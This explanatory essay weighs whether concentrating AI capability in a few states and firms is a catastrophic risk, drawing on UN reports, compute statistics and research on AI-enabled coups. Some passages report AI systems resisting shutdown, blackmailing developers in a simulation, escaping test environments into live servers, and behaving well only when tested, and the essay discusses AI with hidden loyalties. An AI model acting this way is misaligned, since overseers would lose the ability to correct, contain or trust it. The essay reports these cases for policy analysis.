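# Is concentrating AI capability in a few states and firms itself a catastrophic risk?

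## What is concentrated, and how much

A few companies in the United States and China train almost all of the world's most capable AI systems. One view, strong at the United Nations, is that this concentration is a grave danger in itself and that the world gets safer as more countries and people take part in AI and its oversight. Many AI safety researchers think instead that a few leading developers are easier to coordinate, inspect and secure than many.

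The systems in question are general-purpose models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, images and code and can then write, reason, program and carry out tasks. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Many developers keep the finished model on servers they control and sell access to it. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify.

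A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm as severe as mass death, the lasting loss of most people's political power, or human extinction. The definition includes the loss of political power because a small group could in principle seize a state permanently without killing many people. High prices, lost jobs and neglected languages are serious harms, but they count as catastrophic only if they lead to something on that scale.

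Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct, is one possible route to catastrophe. It differs from misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants something terrible. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 experts from around the world wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

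### Five things that can be concentrated

People who argue about concentration may mean the concentration of any of five things: the supply of chips, the training of frontier models, access to the finished models, oversight of the firms that make them, and the income from the models. These are often concentrated together, but one can be concentrated without the others.

If hospitals and ministries in a country with no frontier developer start renting a leading model through an American cloud service, access spreads, and a doctor there can use much the same model as a doctor in California. But the supplier still decides what the model will refuse to do and when to retire it, and can cut the service off. Local regulators gain no right to inspect the model, and the fees go abroad. The United Nations panel described this general pattern, in which countries that depend on foreign models and cloud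 services can use AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

A state may also host computing clusters without fully controlling what runs on them. Epoch AI, a research group, includes a five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi by 2030 in its public list of large computing clusters. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, and several US companies are to help operate it. All of its compute will be counted under the United Arab Emirates in a table organized by location, but the country's control over what runs there will depend on the terms of the partnership.

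Britain shows that a state can do some oversight of AI models without building them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United Kingdom with one notable AI model in 2025, but the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. That work led to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Whether a state can do enough oversight this way is a harder question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

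### Chips, models and users

Chip supply is the most concentrated of the five. According to the United Nations panel, three companies each hold 80% or more of the world market at their own step: ASML in Europe for extreme ultraviolet lithography (the machines that print the finest circuit patterns), TSMC in East Asia for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. The steps follow one another, so a disruption at any one of them holds up the rest. No country has the whole chain, and even the United States, which has many data centres, depends on a foundry in Taiwan. TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025, but the company still makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

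Nvidia's position looks a little weaker when measured by its share of all the AI compute in the world, which Stanford HAI put at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Huawei, China's main alternative, would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips, according to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

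The most quoted figures on compute cover the 500 largest known clusters. The United States had 75% of their computing power, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. The United Nations panel used these shares in July 2026, but Epoch AI dates them to May 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace has held, the total is now about six times what it was in May 2025, and most of the chips running today did not exist then.

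The sample also leaves out any clusters that their owners keep secret. According to *US vs China*, a website that reuses the data, the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance. It also sorts clusters by location, not owner. A newer figure in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, drawn from Epoch's separate data on chip owners, puts China at around 11% of AI compute, measured by electrical power. The two figures measure different things, so the drop from 15% to 11% is not good evidence that China's share has fallen, but they agree on its rough size.

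Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also judged that a lot of the world's AI compute is used outside the top laboratories, though their share may become much larger within a few years.

Model training is more concentrated than hardware ownership. Citing the AI Index, the United Nations panel reported 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The Index chapter that Stanford HAI published gives lower numbers: 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The most likely explanation is timing, since the chapter uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and the underlying database keeps growing. In both versions, the United States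 has about 1.7 times as many models as China.

The definition of "notable" matters more. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or being widely cited, and Stanford HAI warned that the list is not a census. Counting the models also gives a modest research model the same weight as the strongest system of the year. Weighting by compute avoids that last problem. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* added up the estimated training compute of frontier models in the same database, and as of August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

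Private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Stanford HAI counts 95 such models, 87 of them from firms and one from academia alone. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the list.

Access is by far the most widely spread of the five. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, by the United Nations panel's count, although use is far lower in poorer countries. Oversight is less widely spread. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It also cited a UN finding that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Outside researchers also have little information, since developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models on Stanford HAI's list.

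Good figures on income are harder to find. The United Nations panel reported that the three largest sellers of model access to software developers hold over 60% of that market. It worried mostly about economic effects, such as high prices and a shrinking tax base in countries that tax labour. For catastrophic risk, what the income buys matters more. Epoch AI observed that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic add compute faster than the world as a whole. Income from today's models pays for training the next ones, so concentrated income tends to keep training concentrated.

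### Putting a number on it

Economists summarize such shares in one number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the holders' shares. It equals the chance that two units picked at random belong to the same holder, so it runs from almost 0, when there are a huge number of tiny holders, to 1, when one holder has everything.

For the 500 largest known clusters:

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.0100 = 0.595

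This calculation treats the rest of the world as one holder. Splitting its 10% among many countries brings the sum down towards 0.585, so 0.59 is a fair figure either way. By comparison, ten countries with equal shares would score 10 × 0.10² = 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, which is 1.7 for compute by country.

| What is counted | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
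|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest known clusters, by country (May 2025) | 75%, 15%, 10% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Notable models, by country (2025, UN panel's figures) | 55%, 33%, 12% | about 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Compute, by owner (end of 2025) | five firms with 71% | at least 0.10 | at most 10 |
| Lithography, chip making or AI chip design, by firm | one firm with 80% or more | at least 0.64 | at most 1.6 |
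| Ten equal holders, for comparison | 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |

Even if most of the clusters missing from the data are Chinese and the true split is 60%, 30% and 10%, the index falls only to 0.46, the equivalent of about two equal holders. The data would need a very large error for that number to be close to ten.

Whether concentration is measured by country or by firm makes a bigger difference. The figure for owners is a floor, because it assumes that the five big companies have equal shares and ignores everybody else. Still, unless one of the five is far larger than the other four, AI compute is much less concentrated by firm than by country. A treaty between states would therefore involve roughly two parties that matter, fewer than would be needed to get every large owner of chips to follow the same rule.

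### How long a lead lasts

All of these figures are about making AI. They leave out how soon others get AI that is nearly as good, and open-weight models let that happen quickly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag had been only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so the gap was already short then.

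Other measurements of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capability index for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and three months is best treated as the low end of the range.

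In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the closed frontier by more than three months but less than a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Earlier AISI tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a commercial rival of GLM's developer, which is a reason for some caution. But a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight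 models* supports their finding. In that test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

So a handful of firms hold the newest level of capability, but any given level stays exclusive to them for only some months. In some respects, capability is less widely spread than this suggests. Running a large model at scale takes a lot of chips, and those remain concentrated. Downloading a model also doesn't make anyone a frontier developer, and the leading open-weight models come from the same two countries as the closed ones. Finally, as Raschka noted, developers may have reached these scores earlier in private, which would make the true gap wider than the public one.

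How much the lag matters depends on the danger. Some harms, such as AI-written attacks on common software, become possible once AI passes a fixed level of ability. For those, the firms' lead gives the rest of the world a few months to prepare, after which the capability is no longer concentrated. Other dangers come from being ahead of everyone else, as when one company or government could overpower its rivals. The open-weight models of December 2026 do little to reduce these dangers, because the leader has better models by the time they arrive, and when models improve this fast, a three-month lead may be large.

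## The inclusion-first argument, as made at the United Nations

At the United Nations, the usual complaint about concentrated AI is about who decides. A few companies and governments choose which systems to build and how much testing is enough, and everyone else lives with the results. Inclusion-first governance is the view that all countries should make the rules for AI together, and that the world will be safe only if access to AI and the skill to oversee it spread as well. UN officials and experts have made the case piecemeal, in speeches and reports. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

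1. A few actors decide how much risk everyone bears.
2. The people and states exposed to that risk can neither inspect the systems nor refuse them.
3. Dependence on foreign AI lets suppliers coerce a state by threatening to withdraw it.
4. Rules made by a few countries lack legitimacy with the others, who will not reliably comply.
5. So the danger falls when more countries and people take part in AI and its oversight.

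Besides the four statements above, the conclusion requires that the newcomers want more caution than the people who decide now, and that they have some means of getting it. Neither is certain. Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could "compress decades of development into years" when he opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A poor country that believes this may well use its voice to ask for more AI sooner.

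### Which parts are about catastrophe

The claim most directly about catastrophe is that a few actors set everyone's level of risk. IISD, in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, quoted a 2024 UN press release on the worry that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". In Geneva, Guterres spoke more sharply of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

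This could be dangerous as well as unfair, for an ordinary economic reason. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 billion from a model that has a one in a thousand chance of doing $500 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the gain. But if the developer would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 billion, and releasing the model looks profitable. Extinction is a partial exception, since the developer's staff would die too. Even then, they may give little weight to the other eight billion lives, and the firm that sees the least danger can impose the risk on everyone.

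Inspection also helps prevent catastrophe, because a fault that nobody outside the company has looked for can harm people far beyond the company's customers. In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel of scientists wrote that most member states depend on systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". The power to refuse a system helps less against catastrophe, since keeping a chatbot out of a country's schools doesn't protect the country from a pandemic that someone else started with a chatbot's help.

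Coercion through dependence is mostly a matter of sovereignty and unequal power. The panel mentioned "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" when it discussed how poorer countries could become less dependent. According to the United Nations transcript of the report's launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter said in a question that the US government had taken away two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored them only the night before. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Washington was trying to coerce anyone, but it shows that a supplier's government can cut off access. Such coercion would become catastrophic if a country's hospitals, power grid and food supply could not run without the foreign system, or if a supplier could threaten to cut off most of the world at once.

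Legitimacy is about fairness, while compliance with safety rules affects the risk of catastrophe. Whether or not a safety rule is fair or widely supported, it can protect people only if the few parties that matter follow it.

### How the argument developed

Early versions of the argument were mainly about inequality. In *Minding the AI Power Gap* (November 2023), Gruver-Barr and LaForge complained that governments were paying too much attention to misuse and loss of control, and too little to the gap between rich and poor countries. They expected that gap to fuel populism, migration and conflict. Inequality could lead to catastrophe this way, but it would take many steps, and they didn't estimate how likely each step was.

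Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI had similar priorities in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body wrote that AI "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale" and that nobody could justify leaving the decisions to the technology sector. It chose to focus on near-term risks. In May 2024, the UN polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the report. Of these, 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequalities such as wealth and power in a few hands, 72% about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, and fewer than half about AI systems acting on their own in unintended ways.

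In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that called for the Global Dialogue. According to McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), the adopted text left out most of the advisory body's worries about concentration. Guterres has since described the Compact in stronger terms. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, published as *Secretary-General* (2026), he said the Compact had made clear that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The rest of the speech was mostly about development and the gap between North and South, as was his best-known line on the subject from earlier in the year. At a summit in New Delhi, described in the United Nations' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) as the first AI summit in the global South, he said the future of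 AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

The scientific panel went further on 1 July 2026, writing in its summary that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". This is the UN's clearest statement that concentration itself could lead to harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and their agreement carries some weight, but only as evidence that the danger is plausible. The panel offered little evidence for the claim. In the body of its report, it cited two works on this point: an article on "technofascism" by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who sits on the panel, and *Technofeudalism*, a book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Beyond pointing to AI-powered surveillance, it did not explain how concentrated computing power would lead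 to authoritarian rule.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has most closely linked the concentration of AI capability to catastrophe. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", according to Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a 'Handful of Men' Have 'Almost Unlimited'*. In the same speech he said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that he asked for binding rules, independent oversight and clear limits, and that he considered some AI too powerful, such as systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off.

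Such things have happened, though the blackmail has so far occurred only in a simulation. Gizmodo connected the remark to OpenAI agents that escaped an offline test and breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to Claude models that got into the live systems of three organisations. These incidents are evidence that developers lack control of their systems, but they are little help in judging whether there are too few developers. If fifty companies had been running the same tests with the same safeguards, there would probably have been more escapes.

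Türk's November speech, which Kitson (2026) reported from Geneva in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, links catastrophe and concentration better. Türk warned that AI might soon be able to cut off the critical infrastructure of entire countries, "either on its own or in the wrong hands". When people discuss the chances of civilisational collapse, he said, "we need to ask: who decides what chances we take?" That question connects the two issues whether or not the number of developers affects the likelihood of an accident.

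Governments of developing countries have backed parts of this agenda. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on building AI capacity, which means no developing country objected, and Guterres credited China with helping to advance it. More than 20 states have since nominated training and research centres for a UN network to serve developing countries. Both steps are about obtaining AI and using it well. A treaty on autonomous weapons bears more directly on catastrophic risk, and the United Nations advisory body counted 120 states in favour of one. The Western and Eastern European groups at the UN have 52 members in total, so at least 68 of the supporters must come from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean.

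### The 118 countries

The figure of 118 countries outside the major discussions on AI governance comes from the advisory body, which looked at seven international initiatives from 2019 to 2024. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none. These were 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

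The count depends heavily on which initiatives are included. The advisory body left out everything done within the UN, including two General Assembly resolutions on which every member had a vote. It also didn't count a country as taking part because the European Union or the African Union did. Most of the absent countries have little AI industry to regulate. According to slides hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the 118 include nine of the world's top 60 AI nations. The figure is also for mid-2024. All 193 states could attend the Global Dialogue in July 2026, though the scientific panel was still using the figure that month.

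It is harder to say whether these absences make the world less safe, but the advisory body thought they do. It wrote that AI rules "must span the globe to be effective", because otherwise countries will race each other or compete to have the laxest standards. It added that groups with selective membership can defeat their own aims. It expected any future red lines for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, to be enforceable only with global support and monitoring of compliance.

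That seems too strong for a rule about training the largest models. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a rule that both followed would cover nearly all frontier training. Türk's own request for red lines went to a fairly short list of states, namely those that host AI development and those in its supply chains, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

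The case for global rules gets stronger once a capability has spread. The advisory body noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, even as the most advanced systems get more expensive. Limiting a dangerous ability might at first require agreement from two governments and a few firms. Some months later, when anyone can download a model with that ability, it would require agreement from nearly everyone. Countries that had no part in writing the rule might then have little reason to enforce it, and those without trained regulators could not.

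### What the UN has set up

The UN's remedies come from the advisory body's 2024 list, with some changes. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity. They collect evidence and report where scientists agree and disagree, but make no recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that policy advice would politicise the work. The members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks. The first full report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations news release (2026), and the panel can issue shorter briefs in between.

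Governments discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, at which states would compare their rules and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in 2027. The General Assembly has limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. This is a large gap for anyone worried about catastrophe, because war and the armed seizure of a state are mostly outside their remit.

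The other two remedies are meant to build capacity. The network of centres would share knowledge and training, and a Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In July Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. The advisory body had estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. Private investment in AI infrastructure came close to $500 billion in 2025, by Guterres's figure, so the fund would amount to 0.07% to 0.2% of that. It could train many inspectors but would not bring any country near the frontier, and the advisory body did not promise that it would.

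None of this gives a country the right to see an unreleased model or delay a release. The advisory body did consider stronger functions, such as monitoring, verification (checking that parties to an agreement are doing what they promised) and enforcement. But those it consulted said that such functions would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. So a few actors still decide how much risk everyone bears, although the others now have a place to object.

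### How more checkers could help

There is a simple reason why more overseers might make AI safer. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of several checkers has a probability q of missing it. If there are k checkers and they work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is q multiplied by itself k times:

P(all miss) = qᵏ

With q = 0.5, a single checker misses the flaw half the time. Two checkers both miss it 25% of the time, and five all miss it only about 3% of the time. A group can therefore catch most such flaws even if each checker is unreliable.

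The scientific panel's findings suggest that new testers would find different problems. It reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. Its example was an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A tester in Nairobi would probably notice this kind of scam, which one in London or San Francisco could easily miss.

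But the result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is a probability c that something blinds every checker at the same time, for instance because the developer has left the crucial result out of the data it gave them all. Otherwise the checkers work independently, and each misses the flaw with probability r. Then:

P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × rᵏ

If c is 0.2 and r is 0.375, a single checker still misses half of all flaws. Five checkers together miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0074, or about 21%, seven times the figure for independent checkers. More checkers would add almost nothing.

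| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 20 | about one in a million | 20% |

Shared blind spots are common in AI oversight today. Governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to give them, so twenty governments may be relying on the same data. Evaluators who run their own tests can still all be misled if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well, which the United Nations panel described as an emerging problem. Dependence has a similar effect, because a government whose ministries run on a company's cloud service has a reason to keep quiet about that company's faults, as do the company's other customers.

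The panel is itself a shared source, meant to give 193 governments the same evidence. This helps them agree but does not make their judgements independent. The panel also works by consensus. At the launch, Ressa described its findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree will settle on views near the centre. If only three of them foresee a particular danger, the report may omit it, and a government without its own experts would then not hear of it from the UN.

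The checkers' skill also matters. Five independent checkers who each miss 95% of flaws will all miss a given flaw 77% of the time, which is worse than a single checker who misses half. Matching that single checker would take 14 of them. The panel found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so the world may have many potential checkers like these. This is a good argument for the capacity-building part of the UN's plans, but it also suggests that including more countries in meetings would by itself achieve little.

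The value of extra checkers also depends on whether their warnings can stop a release. If a warning from five checkers has a one in ten chance of stopping a release, they prevent about 10% of the disasters, while one mediocre checker with the power to stop it prevents 50%. But if every checker has that power and each raises a false alarm about one safe model in ten, five checkers will block 41% of safe models, and twenty will block 88%. Developers and their governments would be unlikely to tolerate that for long. A workable system would probably need a rule between these extremes, such as a delay when several checkers object and can show why.

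### Does wider use deepen dependence?

McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, thinks the UN is undermining its own goals. The panel deplores the concentration of AI in a few firms while promoting the rapid spread of AI to the rest of the world, which relies on money, chips and expertise from the same firms. A country whose own companies build its data centres may still rely on Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services, and OpenAI models, so it gains more AI but not necessarily more control over it. McNeil thinks the Global Fund could increase this dependence if technology companies contribute computing time and models, because its beneficiaries would grow used to those companies' products.

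The advisory body's plans support this, since its estimate of up to $1 billion a year explicitly included in-kind contributions from the private sector. A company that donates a year of free access to its models helps poor countries and also recruits customers.

Still, the UN has an answer to part of this. Like McNeil, the panel distinguished between access to AI and control over it. It saw open-weight models as a partial solution because the producer can't revoke them, but warned that users can remove the safeguards. The advisory body's plans also included tools for testing models, through the fund, and training for regulators, through the network. A country could use these to examine a foreign system without buying more of it.

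McNeil's objection is therefore strongest against the hope that wider use of AI will reduce concentration, since wider use probably won't and may even increase it. The objection is much weaker against wider oversight, provided that the overseers don't get their computers, data and salaries from the firms they oversee. Some remedies for inequality may even interfere with efforts to prevent catastrophe. Subsidised American or Chinese AI could greatly help a poor country's clinics and schools, but also make its government less willing to report that the supplier's newest model is dangerous.

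### Including governments or including people

Guterres said in Shanghai that every nation needs a seat at the table, by which he meant seats for governments. Ressa told reporters at the panel's launch that 74% of the world is now under autocratic rule. If she is right, much of the new participation would go to rulers whom their people can't remove. The panel warned that AI allows governments to monitor whole populations. Money for computing power and technical training could help them do it. The panel also cited a study across 37 countries that found language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, so autocratic governments may already have some influence over AI that they didn't build.

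In his Shanghai speech, Guterres thanked China for its leadership and called its open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He said that human rights must be protected but did not mention surveillance or censorship. A Secretary-General needs the cooperation of powerful members and so can't be as blunt as an activist. That dependence is also a reason to doubt that a forum of governments will protect people from their own governments.

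Defenders of the UN's approach can point out that its institutions aren't all made up of governments. The panel's members serve as individuals, and one of its two chairs is a journalist. The advisory body wanted companies and civil society in the Dialogue, and insisted on human rights law as the basis for any rules. Türk's office has also been willing to criticise powerful states. According to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), he won his second term in July despite opposition from both Russia and the United States, and in his September speech he criticised Russia's reported use of autonomous drones and demanded accountability for deaths in US immigration custody.

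A better reply is that excluding autocracies from the discussions would not keep them away from AI. China is already one of the two most important countries in AI, so a safety agreement without it would be nearly useless. The leading democracies also might not stay democratic. If a small group took over a country that had most of the world's AI, outsiders with a right to inspect might be among the few people able to notice in time.

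The weight of the objection depends on what a government receives. Computing power and surveillance tools can strengthen an autocrat at home. The right to inspect a foreign laboratory does much less to strengthen him there, though it may give his inspectors a chance to steal what they see. A hostile government has an advantage over a friendly one as a checker, because it is less likely to depend on the same suppliers and has a strong incentive to publicise faults in a rival's model. But it has an equally strong incentive to invent a fault, or to keep a real one secret for its own use.

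## How concentration could end in catastrophe: seized power, preventive war and common failures

Concentrated AI would end in catastrophe only if something else also went wrong. Two countries could hold most of the world's AI for decades without mass deaths or a permanent dictatorship. But a small group might use its AI to take over a state, a country that fears domination might attack the country that leads in AI, or one fault might disable essential services everywhere because they all depend on the same few models. These dangers rest on different assumptions, and some need far more advanced AI than others.

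### Ruling without supporters

Dictators have always needed soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gave the example of Ghana in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Discontent after a military coup there was so widespread that the country eventually returned to a more democratic government.

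In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that this could happen even in an established democracy. They had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

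A coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's theory in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and if nobody visibly resists, the other units go along. By this logic, a plotter with a tenth of the armed forces can win if the rest do nothing, so an army that had replaced only some of its soldiers with machines could already be vulnerable.

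Forethought describes three things that would make such a coup easier: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

Wherever AI replaces soldiers or officials, someone has to decide whom it obeys. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, so a president who wanted their help in breaking the law would have to win them over. Davidson told AXRP that current law might permit a robot army that obeys the commander-in-chief, since the framers never considered one. Such an army could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes robots into service during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state might later find out how much the robots will do on command.

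An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. According to Forethought, that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. Such a scheme would be very hard to carry out today, because building a prominent model takes many skilled people and some of them would notice. It would be easier if AI systems did most of the work of AI development. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought judged in April 2025 that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover.

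Exclusive access means that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a lead of months could put their models enormously ahead of what everyone else can use. The heads of a company or a government might cite security as a reason to keep the strongest models to themselves. They might then use them to outmanoeuvre courts and parliaments, break into military systems, or develop weapons without staff who could warn the public.

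History makes some ways of seizing power more plausible than others. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but generals very rarely overthrow mature democracies. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power have had more success. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian this way. A coup by an AI company has no precedent, apart from a few cases in which rich American firms helped to overthrow governments in very poor countries. So a president using obedient machines to take power seems a more likely danger than a chief executive doing so with a secret army, although the AI company has the technology.

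### One developer or several

A single dominant developer would make all of this more likely. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its models for hidden loyalties, and any AI it used to check them might have the same loyalties. A government that bought all its AI from this developer would have no independent systems to monitor that AI, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect everything from tanks to tax offices. With no competitors, the developer would also have less reason to sell its best models to anyone.

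Having several developers of similar strength would reduce these problems. But a head of state might be able to demand obedient robots from all of them, and a few people within each company could still control its best models. With more companies, there would also be more chief executives who might be tempted to seize power.

A rough calculation shows how these effects compare. If there are n developers, each has a probability a that its leaders ever attempt a coup, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, then for small numbers:

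risk of a successful coup ≈ n × a × s

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of trying to seize power, and an attempt by a single dominant developer would succeed half the time. With one such developer, the risk of a successful seizure is 1%. With five developers, the chance that at least one tries rises to nearly 10%. If the other four help to stop most attempts, so that only 5% succeed, the risk falls to 0.5%. But if 15% succeed, the risk is 1.5%, which is higher than with one developer. Going from one developer to five reduces the risk only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it was.

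If five companies had AI of similar quality, it would probably be harder for one of them to seize power, because the others could detect the plot and help the government resist. If one were a year ahead, the other four might be of little use. This danger therefore depends more on how far ahead the leader is than on how many companies are in the industry. Having more companies also does little to stop a head of state from seizing power. Courts, legislators and rules about who commands the machines are better restraints.

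### Why the new regime might last

Dictatorships end when the ruler dies, allies desert, the people revolt or strike, or a foreign power intervenes. AI could weaken most of these threats. Machines that replaced workers wouldn't strike, and a ruler could also use machines to replace distrusted allies. Forethought suggests that AI systems could go on pursuing the coup leaders' goals far into the future, so the regime might survive even the ruler's death.

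Foreign powers are harder to get rid of. Forethought responds that the country with the best AI might come to dominate all the others, so whoever seized power there would in effect rule the world, but this is a large extra assumption. A second country with comparable AI could put pressure on the regime, shelter its exiles and perhaps outlast it. This is one of the better arguments against letting any single country, even a democratic one, get far ahead.

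It's also easy to exaggerate how bad a given concentration of power is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way of regaining it. A company that gets its way with legislators has a lot of influence, but voters can elect new legislators. Even a successful coup doesn't meet the definition if people can reverse it ten years later. Evidence that AI companies are powerful is therefore not enough to establish a catastrophe.

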